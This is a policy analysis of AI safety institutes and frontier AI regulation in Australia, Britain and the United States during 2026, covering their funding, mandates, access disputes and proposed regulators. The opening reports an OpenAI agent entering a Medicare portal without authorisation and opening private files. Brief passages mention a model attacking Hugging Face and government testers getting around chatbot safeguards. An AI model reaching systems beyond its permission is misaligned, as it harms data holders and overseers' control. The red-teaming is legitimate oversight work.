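In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI that was collecting information on Australian public health spending visited three government websites and, without authorisation, got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It opened private files containing general Medicare data, according to the press report *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* on HeadTopics. OpenAI said the access was unintentional and that its internal investigation had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

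The delay in reporting did more political damage than the breach. OpenAI learned of the incident in August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, in September, but the company did not formally notify the government until a week later. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, then took four more days to investigate and report it to the Signals Directorate. Albanese called the direct consequences minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

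No law required OpenAI to report sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that disclosing such incidents was at their own discretion and that they would welcome a duty to report, according to *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, an account of a Reuters report by the Czech public broadcaster's ČT24. The institute was supposed to identify legal gaps of this kind, but the government learned about this one from an accident and from the company responsible.

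A rapid review of the incident, led by the prime minister's department, produced 18 recommendations. The government published them on 10 November 2026 and accepted them all. They include considering a deadline for reporting cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which a system acts against its intended purpose. Officials will also consider a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. The full report remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot check how the reviewers reached these recommendations from one minor breach. Albanese suggested that it was withheld for national security reasons.

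### The proposed regulator

On the same day Albanese and three senior ministers announced that they would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them, with "significant penalties" for breaches. The duties would form part of the AI Standards, whose purpose had thus grown considerably since July. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) listed six. A frontier company operating in Australia would have to:

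- keep security controls in place at every stage of developing and deploying a model
- identify and manage the serious risks of its models
- allow independent evaluation of them
- notify the Australian government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

The third duty would change the institute's position most. Access that companies now give voluntarily would become a legal requirement, and a company that refused could face a penalty. The regulator would enforce the duties while the institute supplied technical expertise. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported officials saying the institute would carry out the independent assessments, but HeadTopics and ČT24 described evaluation as a power of the regulator. Both could be true if the regulator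 ordered an evaluation and the institute ran it. The bill will have to specify each body's role in evaluations, because a company needs to know whose request it must obey and who may see its secrets.

The fourth duty addresses the Medicare case most directly, but its effect would have been limited. A company can report only what it knows about, and OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until August. With a strict deadline, the government would have found out weeks earlier than it did. It would have found out in June only if OpenAI had monitored its agents better, which falls under the first two duties, or if government agencies had noticed the intrusion themselves.

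As of early December 2026, the government had published no draft bill, start date or threshold for deciding which companies and models count as frontier. According to ČT24, it wanted to put the law to parliament in 2027. Cabinet had agreed the plan only on the morning of the announcement, and government sources would not confirm whether they had consulted AI companies. OpenAI was not expected to face a penalty for the June breach.

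Reactions were fairly warm. The opposition welcomed the safeguards while asking the government to protect innovation, which makes a lasting law more likely. The Australian Computer Society raised the problem of staffing and asked how the government would know that its evaluators were competent. That question is more pressing because, under the published figures, the institute's funding falls by about a quarter in 2027–28, which could be just when the regulator starts to need its help.

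A joint parliamentary committee addressed some of this in its final report, published by 2 December, though its recommendations do not change the law by themselves. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the 46 recommendations include more money for the institute and a standing parliamentary committee on AI. The committee also proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems. Since most frontier training happens abroad, it suggested that a company could satisfy Australian requirements through safety institutes in other countries. This would spare Australia from duplicating tests it can barely afford, provided that the foreign institute has good access and its government lets it share the results.

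### Whether the regulator reverses the flexible approach

Ministers can argue that the regulator completes their original plan. They said in 2025 that they would rely on existing law, watch for gaps and legislate where necessary, and they proposed a law to fill a gap within about two months of learning of it. The proposal covers only frontier companies and leaves other uses of AI to existing agencies, so it does not bring back the guardrails for high-risk settings. The sixth duty is also meant to build flexibility into the law, by requiring companies to keep up with rules that change.

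Even so, the change from what the same ministers said a year earlier is large. Charlton had argued that new rules would be obsolete within months and that Australia did not need a new source of authority for AI, but the government now wants both new rules and a new authority. The Medicare incident also exposed a weakness in his first argument. A duty to report a breach promptly, or to let evaluators in, does not become obsolete when a better model comes out, although a legal threshold based on a model's size or test scores might. Parliament could therefore put the duties in the act and leave the thresholds to rules that the regulator can revise.

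The evidence points to a reversal on regulation but not on the institute. Under the plan announced in November, the regulator would have a basis in law, while the institute would remain a unit of the industry department. If parliament passes the plan in that form, the law will require companies to accept evaluation, but a minister will still be able to shrink or close the institute, the body most likely to carry it out. The bill could avoid this by giving the institute its own statutory functions or, more simply, by requiring the government to maintain a qualified evaluator without specifying which one.

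The measures ministers announced in November do not restore the advisory council. Its members could have argued publicly for a reporting duty before June 2026, although they would not have detected an agent in a Medicare portal and the government might have ignored their advice. Walsh made the general case for early regulation in December 2025, speaking as a professor in a radio interview.

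## The United Kingdom: a well-funded institute inside a ministry, without a statute

Since November 2023, British ministers have founded the AI institute AISI, renamed it, taken some subjects out of its remit, increased its funding and moved it to another department, all without an act of Parliament. Labour promised in 2024 to put binding duties on the largest AI developers, but by early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do so.

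Two parliamentary committees called for new AI legislation in the autumn of 2026. Between their reports, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI. AISI negotiated its access back within weeks, and a British statute would probably not have restored it sooner.

### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce with £100 million to spend. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary announced it in April 2023 and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair. Hogarth reported directly to both. The taskforce's job was to research the safety of advanced models, find new uses for AI in public services, and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities.

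In November 2023 ministers split up these three jobs. The research team became the core of the new institute, a directorate of the science ministry (DSIT), while the ministry's policy officials kept the other two jobs. The people testing models therefore no longer had to promote AI as well, although they worked for the same secretary of state as the people who did.

Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, set the mandate. The government's founding paper gave the institute four priorities for its tests: abilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and signs that people could lose control of a system. The government also promised the institute priority access to public supercomputers and kept the taskforce's outside advisory board. Leading AI companies had already pledged to give the taskforce early access to their models,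 and the government said it would ask them to do the same for the institute.

The same paper called the institute a permanent feature of the field, but this was not legally binding. AISI has lasted because successive governments wanted it. Labour kept it after winning the election of July 2024. Business Standard reported that in September 2026 Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, argued on a trip to the United Nations that AISI should play a leading part in AI safety worldwide.

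### Hiring and pay

Civil service salaries are far below what AI companies pay, so AISI needed a pay exception to recruit from them. In job advertisements in 2024 and 2025, it offered the most senior researchers about £145,000 a year. More than half of that was a technical allowance, added to an ordinary civil service salary. The allowance needed approval inside government but no legislation. People who want an arm's-length institute often argue that it would be freer to set pay, and AISI got much of that freedom while staying inside the ministry.

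Many recruits still took a pay cut. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, put AISI's technical staff at more than 100 and said they came from universities, safety organisations and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That figure excludes policy and administrative staff, so the total must be higher, and it is weaker evidence than a set of accounts because it comes from a columnist.

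The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile, describes four specialists in a government building on Parliament Square trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax as a weapon. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm they had built for the purpose. Few career officials could do this work, so AISI recruits from the companies it tests.

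Staff recruited from AI companies may go easy on former colleagues or hope to return. The founding paper added to this risk by welcoming secondments, in which companies lend staff to the government. The little public evidence on staff opinion suggests the opposite problem. According to Mint, many AISI staff worry privately about new systems and want the government to intervene more, but strict non-disclosure agreements keep them from saying so in public.

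### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary after the election, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The press release, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would work more closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

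Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected priorities that the team had "always focussed on". He had said in the press release that its work would not change.

He was mostly right about security, as only the crime team was really new. The 2023 paper had already put cyber crime and biological and chemical weapons under its first testing priority, and had listed both safety and security as in scope. It defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, so "security" has a much broader meaning in the new name.

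Kyle's case was weaker on bias. The 2023 paper included plans for tests of biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy, and for research into finding bias in training data. The institute may have done little of this work by 2025, but it was part of the mandate until Kyle removed it.

He argued that other parts of DSIT already covered bias, through a competition for technical solutions and through work on AI assurance, meaning checks that a system does what its supplier claims. A specialist institute can reasonably leave such work to others. But in January, a month before the institute gave up the subject, DSIT had broken up its most experienced team on bias, the successor to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had carried out the government's review of bias in algorithms.

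Kyle's statement cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility of danger from models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute therefore kept its research on loss of control, one of the more contested parts of its original mandate, even though its new name suggested a focus on crime and national security.

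A statute might not have prevented any of this. Kyle would have needed Parliament's consent to drop bias if an act had listed it among the institute's functions, but not if the act had given AISI only a general mission to study serious AI risks. His freedom to change the institute's work was also useful, since it let him add the crime team with a single announcement.

The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. It quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as looking forward to exploring how the company's Claude models could help government agencies. The government was becoming a partner, and possibly a customer, of a company whose models its own institute tests. There is no evidence that this affected any test, but it is a good reason to give AISI some independence from ministers who want such deals.

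### The money

Ministers have made four main funding decisions for AISI and its predecessor, but the public record is vague about which years most of them cover.

| Date | Decision | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce | No published end date, but the taskforce had a budget for 2024–25 |
| November 2023 | The 2024–25 budget repeated every year, on a condition | The rest of the decade |
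| 2025 | £240 million | Probably the spending review period |
| October 2026 | A further £120 million | Not stated |

Under the condition in the second row, the institute had to show it still needed that level of public money. The founding paper promised the funding level without giving a figure for the 2024–25 budget.

Mint reported the £240 million together with an annual budget of about £66 million, but the two figures do not quite match. The 2025 spending review set day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets for four. The £240 million would average £80 million a year over three years, or £60 million a year over four. The £66 million may be the budget for a single year, or an average over some other period.

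The latest increase came with the Budget of 28 October 2026. Shortly before it, the government promised in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) to give AISI an additional £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards. The Treasury did not state the period, but it specified three years for the £23 million it gave a new institute on the economics of AI. If AISI's money also covers three years, it adds £40 million a year and raises the annual budget by about 60%, to roughly £106 million. Over five years, it would add £24 million a year. AISI's managers need to know the period before they offer long contracts.

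Industry supported the increase. The trade association techUK had asked for it in its Budget submission and called it a "welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026). Companies have little to fear from an institute that cannot fine them, and its testing helps to reassure their customers. A regulator with a similar budget might get less support from them.

The same Budget package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab's work differs from testing models, but the credits make the government more dependent on two companies that AISI examines.

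### The move to the Cabinet Office

On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would break up DSIT, AISI's original host, and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy and for the civil service's own use of AI moved with AISI. The prime minister also got a new AI Taskforce and an adviser on AI.

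The break-up came suddenly, while DSIT was still taking on new functions. Its annual report for 2025–26 described a merger with the UK Space Agency due on 1 April 2026, less than four months before the break-up was announced. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around would cause more uncertainty and a loss of focus, just when DSIT had recovered from the disruption of its own creation.

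The move has an advantage for AISI because its access to models depends partly on relations with Washington, and the Cabinet Office is better placed than a science ministry to bring in the prime minister. But AISI is now closer to the politicians, and it still shares a department with the officials who promote AI. An arm's-length body would have changed sponsors in July too, but its board, contracts and staff rules would have stayed the same.

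The reorganisation also complicated scrutiny. The Commons committee that examined AISI that autumn formally oversees the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which AISI is not part of.

### The law that ministers promised

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's programme for the parliamentary session, repeated the aim but named no bill. In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that legislation would follow within about a year and would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. He also said ministers would give AISI more independence by making it an arm's-length body.

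Making the agreements binding would have required an act of Parliament, because it would have put legal duties on companies. Ministers could have given AISI its own board without an act, by setting it up as a government-owned company. They did neither, so the delayed bill does not fully explain the institute's status.

The government delayed the bill during 2025. The Guardian reported in February that ministers were holding it back because they wanted to align with the Trump administration, and in June that Kyle now preferred a broader bill, which would also cover copyright and take at least another year. Unnamed sources gave the first reason and the government gave the second, and both may be true. By then, a dispute over how AI companies use the work of writers and musicians had taken up much of the government's attention.

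Ministers also had an argument of principle. Kanishka Narayan, who became AI minister in September 2025, made it in a written answer in April 2026, included in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that because AI has so many applications, the government believes the vast majority of systems should be regulated "at the point of use". AISI's role was to gather evidence about the risks and inform the government's decisions.

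This works well for many products. A tool that reads X-rays raises medical questions, and a medical regulator can answer them. It works less well for a model that could help someone make a weapon, regardless of the model's intended use, or for an agent that breaks out of its test environment before anyone has bought it. Narayan's phrase "vast majority" allows for such exceptions, which the frontier bill was supposed to address.

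Others in Parliament have grown impatient. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reported in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), one speaker cited the view of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". Backbenchers have tried several times to pass their own legislation. The latest attempt, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, is an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, but such bills rarely become law without government support. The commentary, written by lawyers, recalls that an earlier government cited flexibility and innovation to justify its approach, and that they asked at the time whether some issues would fall between regulators.

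Narayan sounded more willing to act in a speech on 12 October 2026, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the plans he described were modest. According to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the government would look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that this included no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She added that a reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services that suffer an attack, and not on the company whose model caused it.

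### Two committees call for a regulator

In a report published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which consists of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single independent oversight body, established by law, with power to write codes of practice and punish breaches. According to IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee's main complaint was that regulators currently cannot test an AI system before release or stop a dangerous one from being released.

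The committee's scheme would increase duties with risk. Low-risk systems would face few requirements, high-risk ones might need approval before release, and the law would ban some uses, such as subliminal manipulation. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) noted that the duties would cover the whole supply chain, because the committee thought existing law put too much responsibility on the organisations that use AI and too little on the companies that design it. Most of the scheme concerns everyday decisions about people, which AISI does not study. The proposed body would be much closer to an equality or data protection regulator than to a testing laboratory.

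The existing regulators doubted that the law was inadequate. Three of them told the committee in February that their main constraint was money and that the Equality Act already covered much of the discrimination AI could cause. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported that they preferred a coordinating body to a single powerful regulator. They had an interest in this view, since a new regulator might take over some of their work. They also confirmed that none of them could refuse or pre-approve a new AI product.

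A statute does not necessarily protect a body's budget. An act of Parliament established the Equality and Human Rights Commission, but its funding has stood at £17.1 million since 2012. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that this amounted to a 35% cut. AISI, which has no act, received successive large increases over a much shorter period.

The second report dealt directly with frontier models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished the day with AISI and government officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published a first report on 18 November.

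The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called AISI's work "invaluable" but listed ten gaps around it. The most relevant to AISI is its lack of any statutory power to get access to models. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early testing or incident disclosure. It also does not settle what happens when a company and the institute disagree about whether a model is safe. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company applies its own safety threshold and judges whether its own models meet it.

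The committee proposed dividing the work between three parties. SCL, the British society for technology law, set out the scheme in its account of the report:

- Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept.
- AISI would supply the technical evidence for those decisions.
- A new statutory regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce them.

The regulator could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. The committee wanted a bill in the next parliamentary session, which probably means 2027 at the earliest.

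There is a good case for keeping AISI and the regulator apart. Companies show AISI unfinished models and discuss their weaknesses partly because it cannot punish them, and they might share much less with an inspector. Scientists can also report awkward results more freely if they do not have to defend a ban in court. But companies would soon learn that AISI's findings reach the regulator, so separation would protect openness less than it first seems. The regulator would also need enough experts of its own to understand and challenge those findings, and would have to recruit them from the same small group as AISI.

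The committee's economic argument is less persuasive. It used OECD estimates to calculate that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. The MPs may be right that recent accidents have damaged trust, but the OECD estimated what AI might add to productivity, not how much of that gain depends on a regulator. The £400 billion figure therefore does not support the MPs' particular bill.

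By early December the government had not published a reply to *Guardrails for growth*. It normally has two months to respond, so a reply would be due in mid-January 2027. An act along the lines the committee proposed could strengthen AISI by guaranteeing it access to models, while leaving the institute itself without a founding statute, as Australia's plans do for its own institute.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

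The institute's access to models had been patchy from the start. In May 2024 the Commons science committee found that some developers had not let it test models before release, despite what companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit. The committee asked the next government to name those developers, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. In January 2026 ministers were still unwilling to do so. Narayan was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their newest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. He replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

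The American government became a second obstacle in 2026, when it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In June, when two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were unavailable worldwide, a minister assured the Lords that AISI had been able to test both (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). In July, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* drew a gloomier lesson, warning that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for critical technology. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said the country could lose access "at the whim of its partners".

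That September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quoted the explanation that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. De Zoete added that AISI still received some of the world's most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

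On 24 September, Politico reported the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to examine new models and secure US systems before sharing the models with allies. This is a reasonable concern if a model can find weaknesses in government networks. The request was therefore for a delay, not a permanent ban, although a long delay can use up all the time for testing before release.

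The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early tests of Astra, unless the Americans had finished their own review first. It is also unclear why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) described Anthropic as declining to submit a model. Mint inferred that Anthropic was following the White House's request. Bloomberg had reported only that the company gave no explanation.

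British officials played down the problem in public while ministers negotiated. Narayan later said the government had worked with Washington and the companies for several weeks, at the UN and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. He announced in his speech of 12 October that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

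Argon is a Google model, but the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models, so the announcement did not show whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or any other model it had missed. Press reports that the Trump administration had changed its position support a general restoration of access, though ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

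When reporters asked about access, Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express. He was still very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

### Whether a statute would have changed the outcome

A law that only established AISI would have made no difference, because nobody was trying to close the institute and its money and staff were secure throughout. The problem was that American companies and the US government controlled the models.

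A duty to submit models for testing looks more useful, but it probably would not have helped with Mythos 5.1. Such a duty would most naturally be a condition on selling in Britain, so it would not have applied to a model that no organisation outside the United States had. With Astra, it would have required OpenAI to do what it did voluntarily.

Parliament could write a broader law that covered any developer with a British office, including for models it had not released there. This would fit the Commons committee's wish to regulate development as well as release. Such a law would have been difficult to enforce against a hostile White House. A company could have cited its British duty to refuse a request from the president's staff, since such a request does not by itself override a foreign statute. But the administration had already shown that it was prepared to block foreign access outright,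 and OpenAI or Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed a formal American order even if that meant a British fine. The committee acknowledged that most developers of the leading models are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. The main partial exception is Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and it was not part of the reported request.

The law would have had more effect on models that companies did want to sell in Britain. Before launching, a developer would have had to wait for the American review and give AISI time to test the model. British customers would have received it later, but with AISI's testing already done. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often AISI finds serious problems and whether anyone can make the company fix them. Under the committee's plan, the new regulator would have that power.

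A testing duty might also have made the negotiations harder. Trump had just dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and he could have seen a British demand backed by fines as an example. Ministers were instead asking for continued cooperation with an institute whose work was also useful to the Americans. In June, for instance, a member of the Lords said that AISI had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards, which both Anthropic and the US government had good reason to want to know about.

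A much smaller law could require the government to tell Parliament, in confidence if necessary, whenever a developer refuses or delays access to a major model. In this episode, the public learned from a letter to MPs that AISI had missed Mythos 5.1, and learned of the White House's request from a leak. The law would not force companies to give access, but MPs would no longer have to rely on letters and leaks to find out how much AISI is able to test.

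## The United States: an institute that outlived a change of president and still lacks a law

The American institute has had three names since 2023 but has kept most of its original tasks and its place inside the standards agency NIST. Congress has never passed a law establishing it. In 2026 the Trump administration removed its new director after four days and stopped it from publishing test results, yet asked Congress to raise its budget from $11 million to $28 million. A House committee voted unanimously that June to establish the institute in law, but Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

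### Creation and renaming

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and within days the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, later summarised the institute's purpose as leading American efforts on AI safety and trust, partly by evaluating advanced models. The institute survived President Trump's revocation of the order because NIST did not need an order to keep employing its staff.

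For several months the institute's future was unclear. It had no part in an AI summit in Paris early that year. At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that, according to a draft announcement, the institute would keep largely the same responsibilities and still have "safety" in its name. A few days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name that dropped the word, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

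In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. The institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone. His remarks at an awards ceremony on 27 May were more accurate, because they described what the institute was already doing. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted him as saying that people wanted "a place to go" to find out whether someone had checked a model, and that the government would not regulate it.

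| | US AI Safety Institute, to June 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Lead US efforts on AI safety and trust | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Subjects of testing | Biology, cyber attacks, software development and safeguards, in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet tests | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
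| Foreign models | Not a stated priority | Their capabilities and adoption, and possible backdoors or covert influence |
| Work abroad | Joint tests and shared methods with other institutes | Guard against burdensome foreign regulation and seek US dominance of international standards |
| Host body | NIST | NIST |

Testing and voluntary access therefore continued. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), MacKenzie said that the core mission was continuing under a new name. That is accurate for the laboratory work, but the centre's international role changed a good deal. It had helped to found a network for sharing methods, and now it also had to defend American companies against other countries' rules.

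The word "demonstrable" could also narrow the centre's research, because a model's ability to find a software flaw is easier to demonstrate than a possible future loss of control. AISI kept loss of control in its remit when Britain renamed it. The US centre has given the subject some attention. In autumn 2026, NIST announced its guidance on preparing for incidents while developers train and evaluate AI systems. A few months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools.

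CAISI's work on foreign models produced results sooner. In autumn 2025 it published a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones, including the possible effects on national security. Both parties in Congress cared about Chinese systems, and the centre could study publicly available ones without the developer's permission.

The second renaming changed even less. Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as far as the law allowed, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Within two weeks CAISI had become CAISSI, but NIST kept almost the same mission statement on its website, with "SI" in place of "AI". The administration could do this easily because no law set the centre's name.

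### The centre's work in 2026

In February the centre began an initiative on AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reported that the centre planned to support industry standards and open protocols, and to research how to secure agents and verify their identity. In March it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI platform for federal agencies. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) described plans for guidelines on testing a system before an agency uses it and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. This work gives the centre users across the government, including in agencies with little interest in frontier models.

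NIST also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, the group of outside organisations that had formed around the original institute. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reported in May that the group had become the NIST AI Consortium, with a broader focus on measurement, innovation and adoption.

The agreements the centre announced that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were more important for frontier testing. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what a model can do without spending most of their time working around its safeguards. The agreements also allowed tests in classified settings, with specialists from other agencies taking part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST said the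 agreements built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan.

The institute's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, has lasted through all three of the institute's names. They announced a research agreement in February 2025, under the original name, and published their first benchmark, DualChem, on 28 October 2026. It covers chemistry that people could use for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject and experts assembled 600 questions. The questions are ambiguous ones that a legitimate chemist might ask, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests.

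Scale tested about 30 frontier models. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected them to. Scale did not release the questions publicly because developers can train models on widely distributed tests, deliberately or not, and a high score then means little.

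### A director removed and reports withheld

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) gives the most detailed account of the centre's troubles. Transformer is a publication on AI whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety work, so it has some sympathy for the centre. The article reported four problems, and a later Associated Press investigation supports two of them well.

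In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as the centre's head. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* confirmed that he lost the job within days. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, a motive that is harder to verify. Officials could reasonably have worried about a former employee supervising tests of Anthropic's models, but they knew about his career before they hired him. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

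The episode probably made recruitment harder. The centre, like AISI, has to hire many of its specialists from AI companies, and a candidate facing a pay cut now also has to consider the risk of losing the government job in the first week.

In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reported no explanation, and AP did not mention the deletion. NIST had announced the agreements at the start of the month, and there is no evidence that the department cancelled them. But the deletion removed an official public description of their terms, which no law had required the department to publish.

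In June the administration stopped the centre publishing its assessments of models. AP found in November that the centre was still not releasing them, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The centre continued to issue guidance, and Scale published the chemistry benchmark. There can be good reasons to withhold findings that would help an attacker or reveal a company's secrets, but the institute's report on o1 had left out sensitive details and still described how the tests worked and gave their results. Without such reports, outsiders cannot judge either the models or the quality of the testing.

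Transformer's last complaint was about influence. That summer the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's main testing team, formally made the decision on Anthropic's models. But Transformer described the outcome as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

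The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the model went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. He later held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials. But Politico did not include him in its list, which Transformer repeated, of the officials who discussed the government's first response to Mythos. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

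Transformer also noted that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is some evidence that CAISI had little influence, but it may have reported its findings privately, since much of its work concerns national security and the administration had just stopped it publishing assessments. AP's report that the centre "kept a low profile" is consistent with Transformer's account but does not confirm how little influence it had on each decision.

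White House officials had meanwhile taken a more direct role in running the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage it. Cairncross's office had asked American companies in September to delay British testing. The administration now planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

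A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The decisions on Mythos make this explanation plausible, and officials who work near the president's advisers might be harder to ignore. However, working there could also discourage them from reporting an unwelcome result. AP's sources described staff reporting to the White House informally, which broadly fits the plan. The two accounts rely on different anonymous officials, and neither establishes whether the three people had moved by November.

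### The order, the accord and the force

Between June and October 2026, the Trump administration adopted three measures on advanced AI without legislation, but only the first gave the centre an identifiable role.

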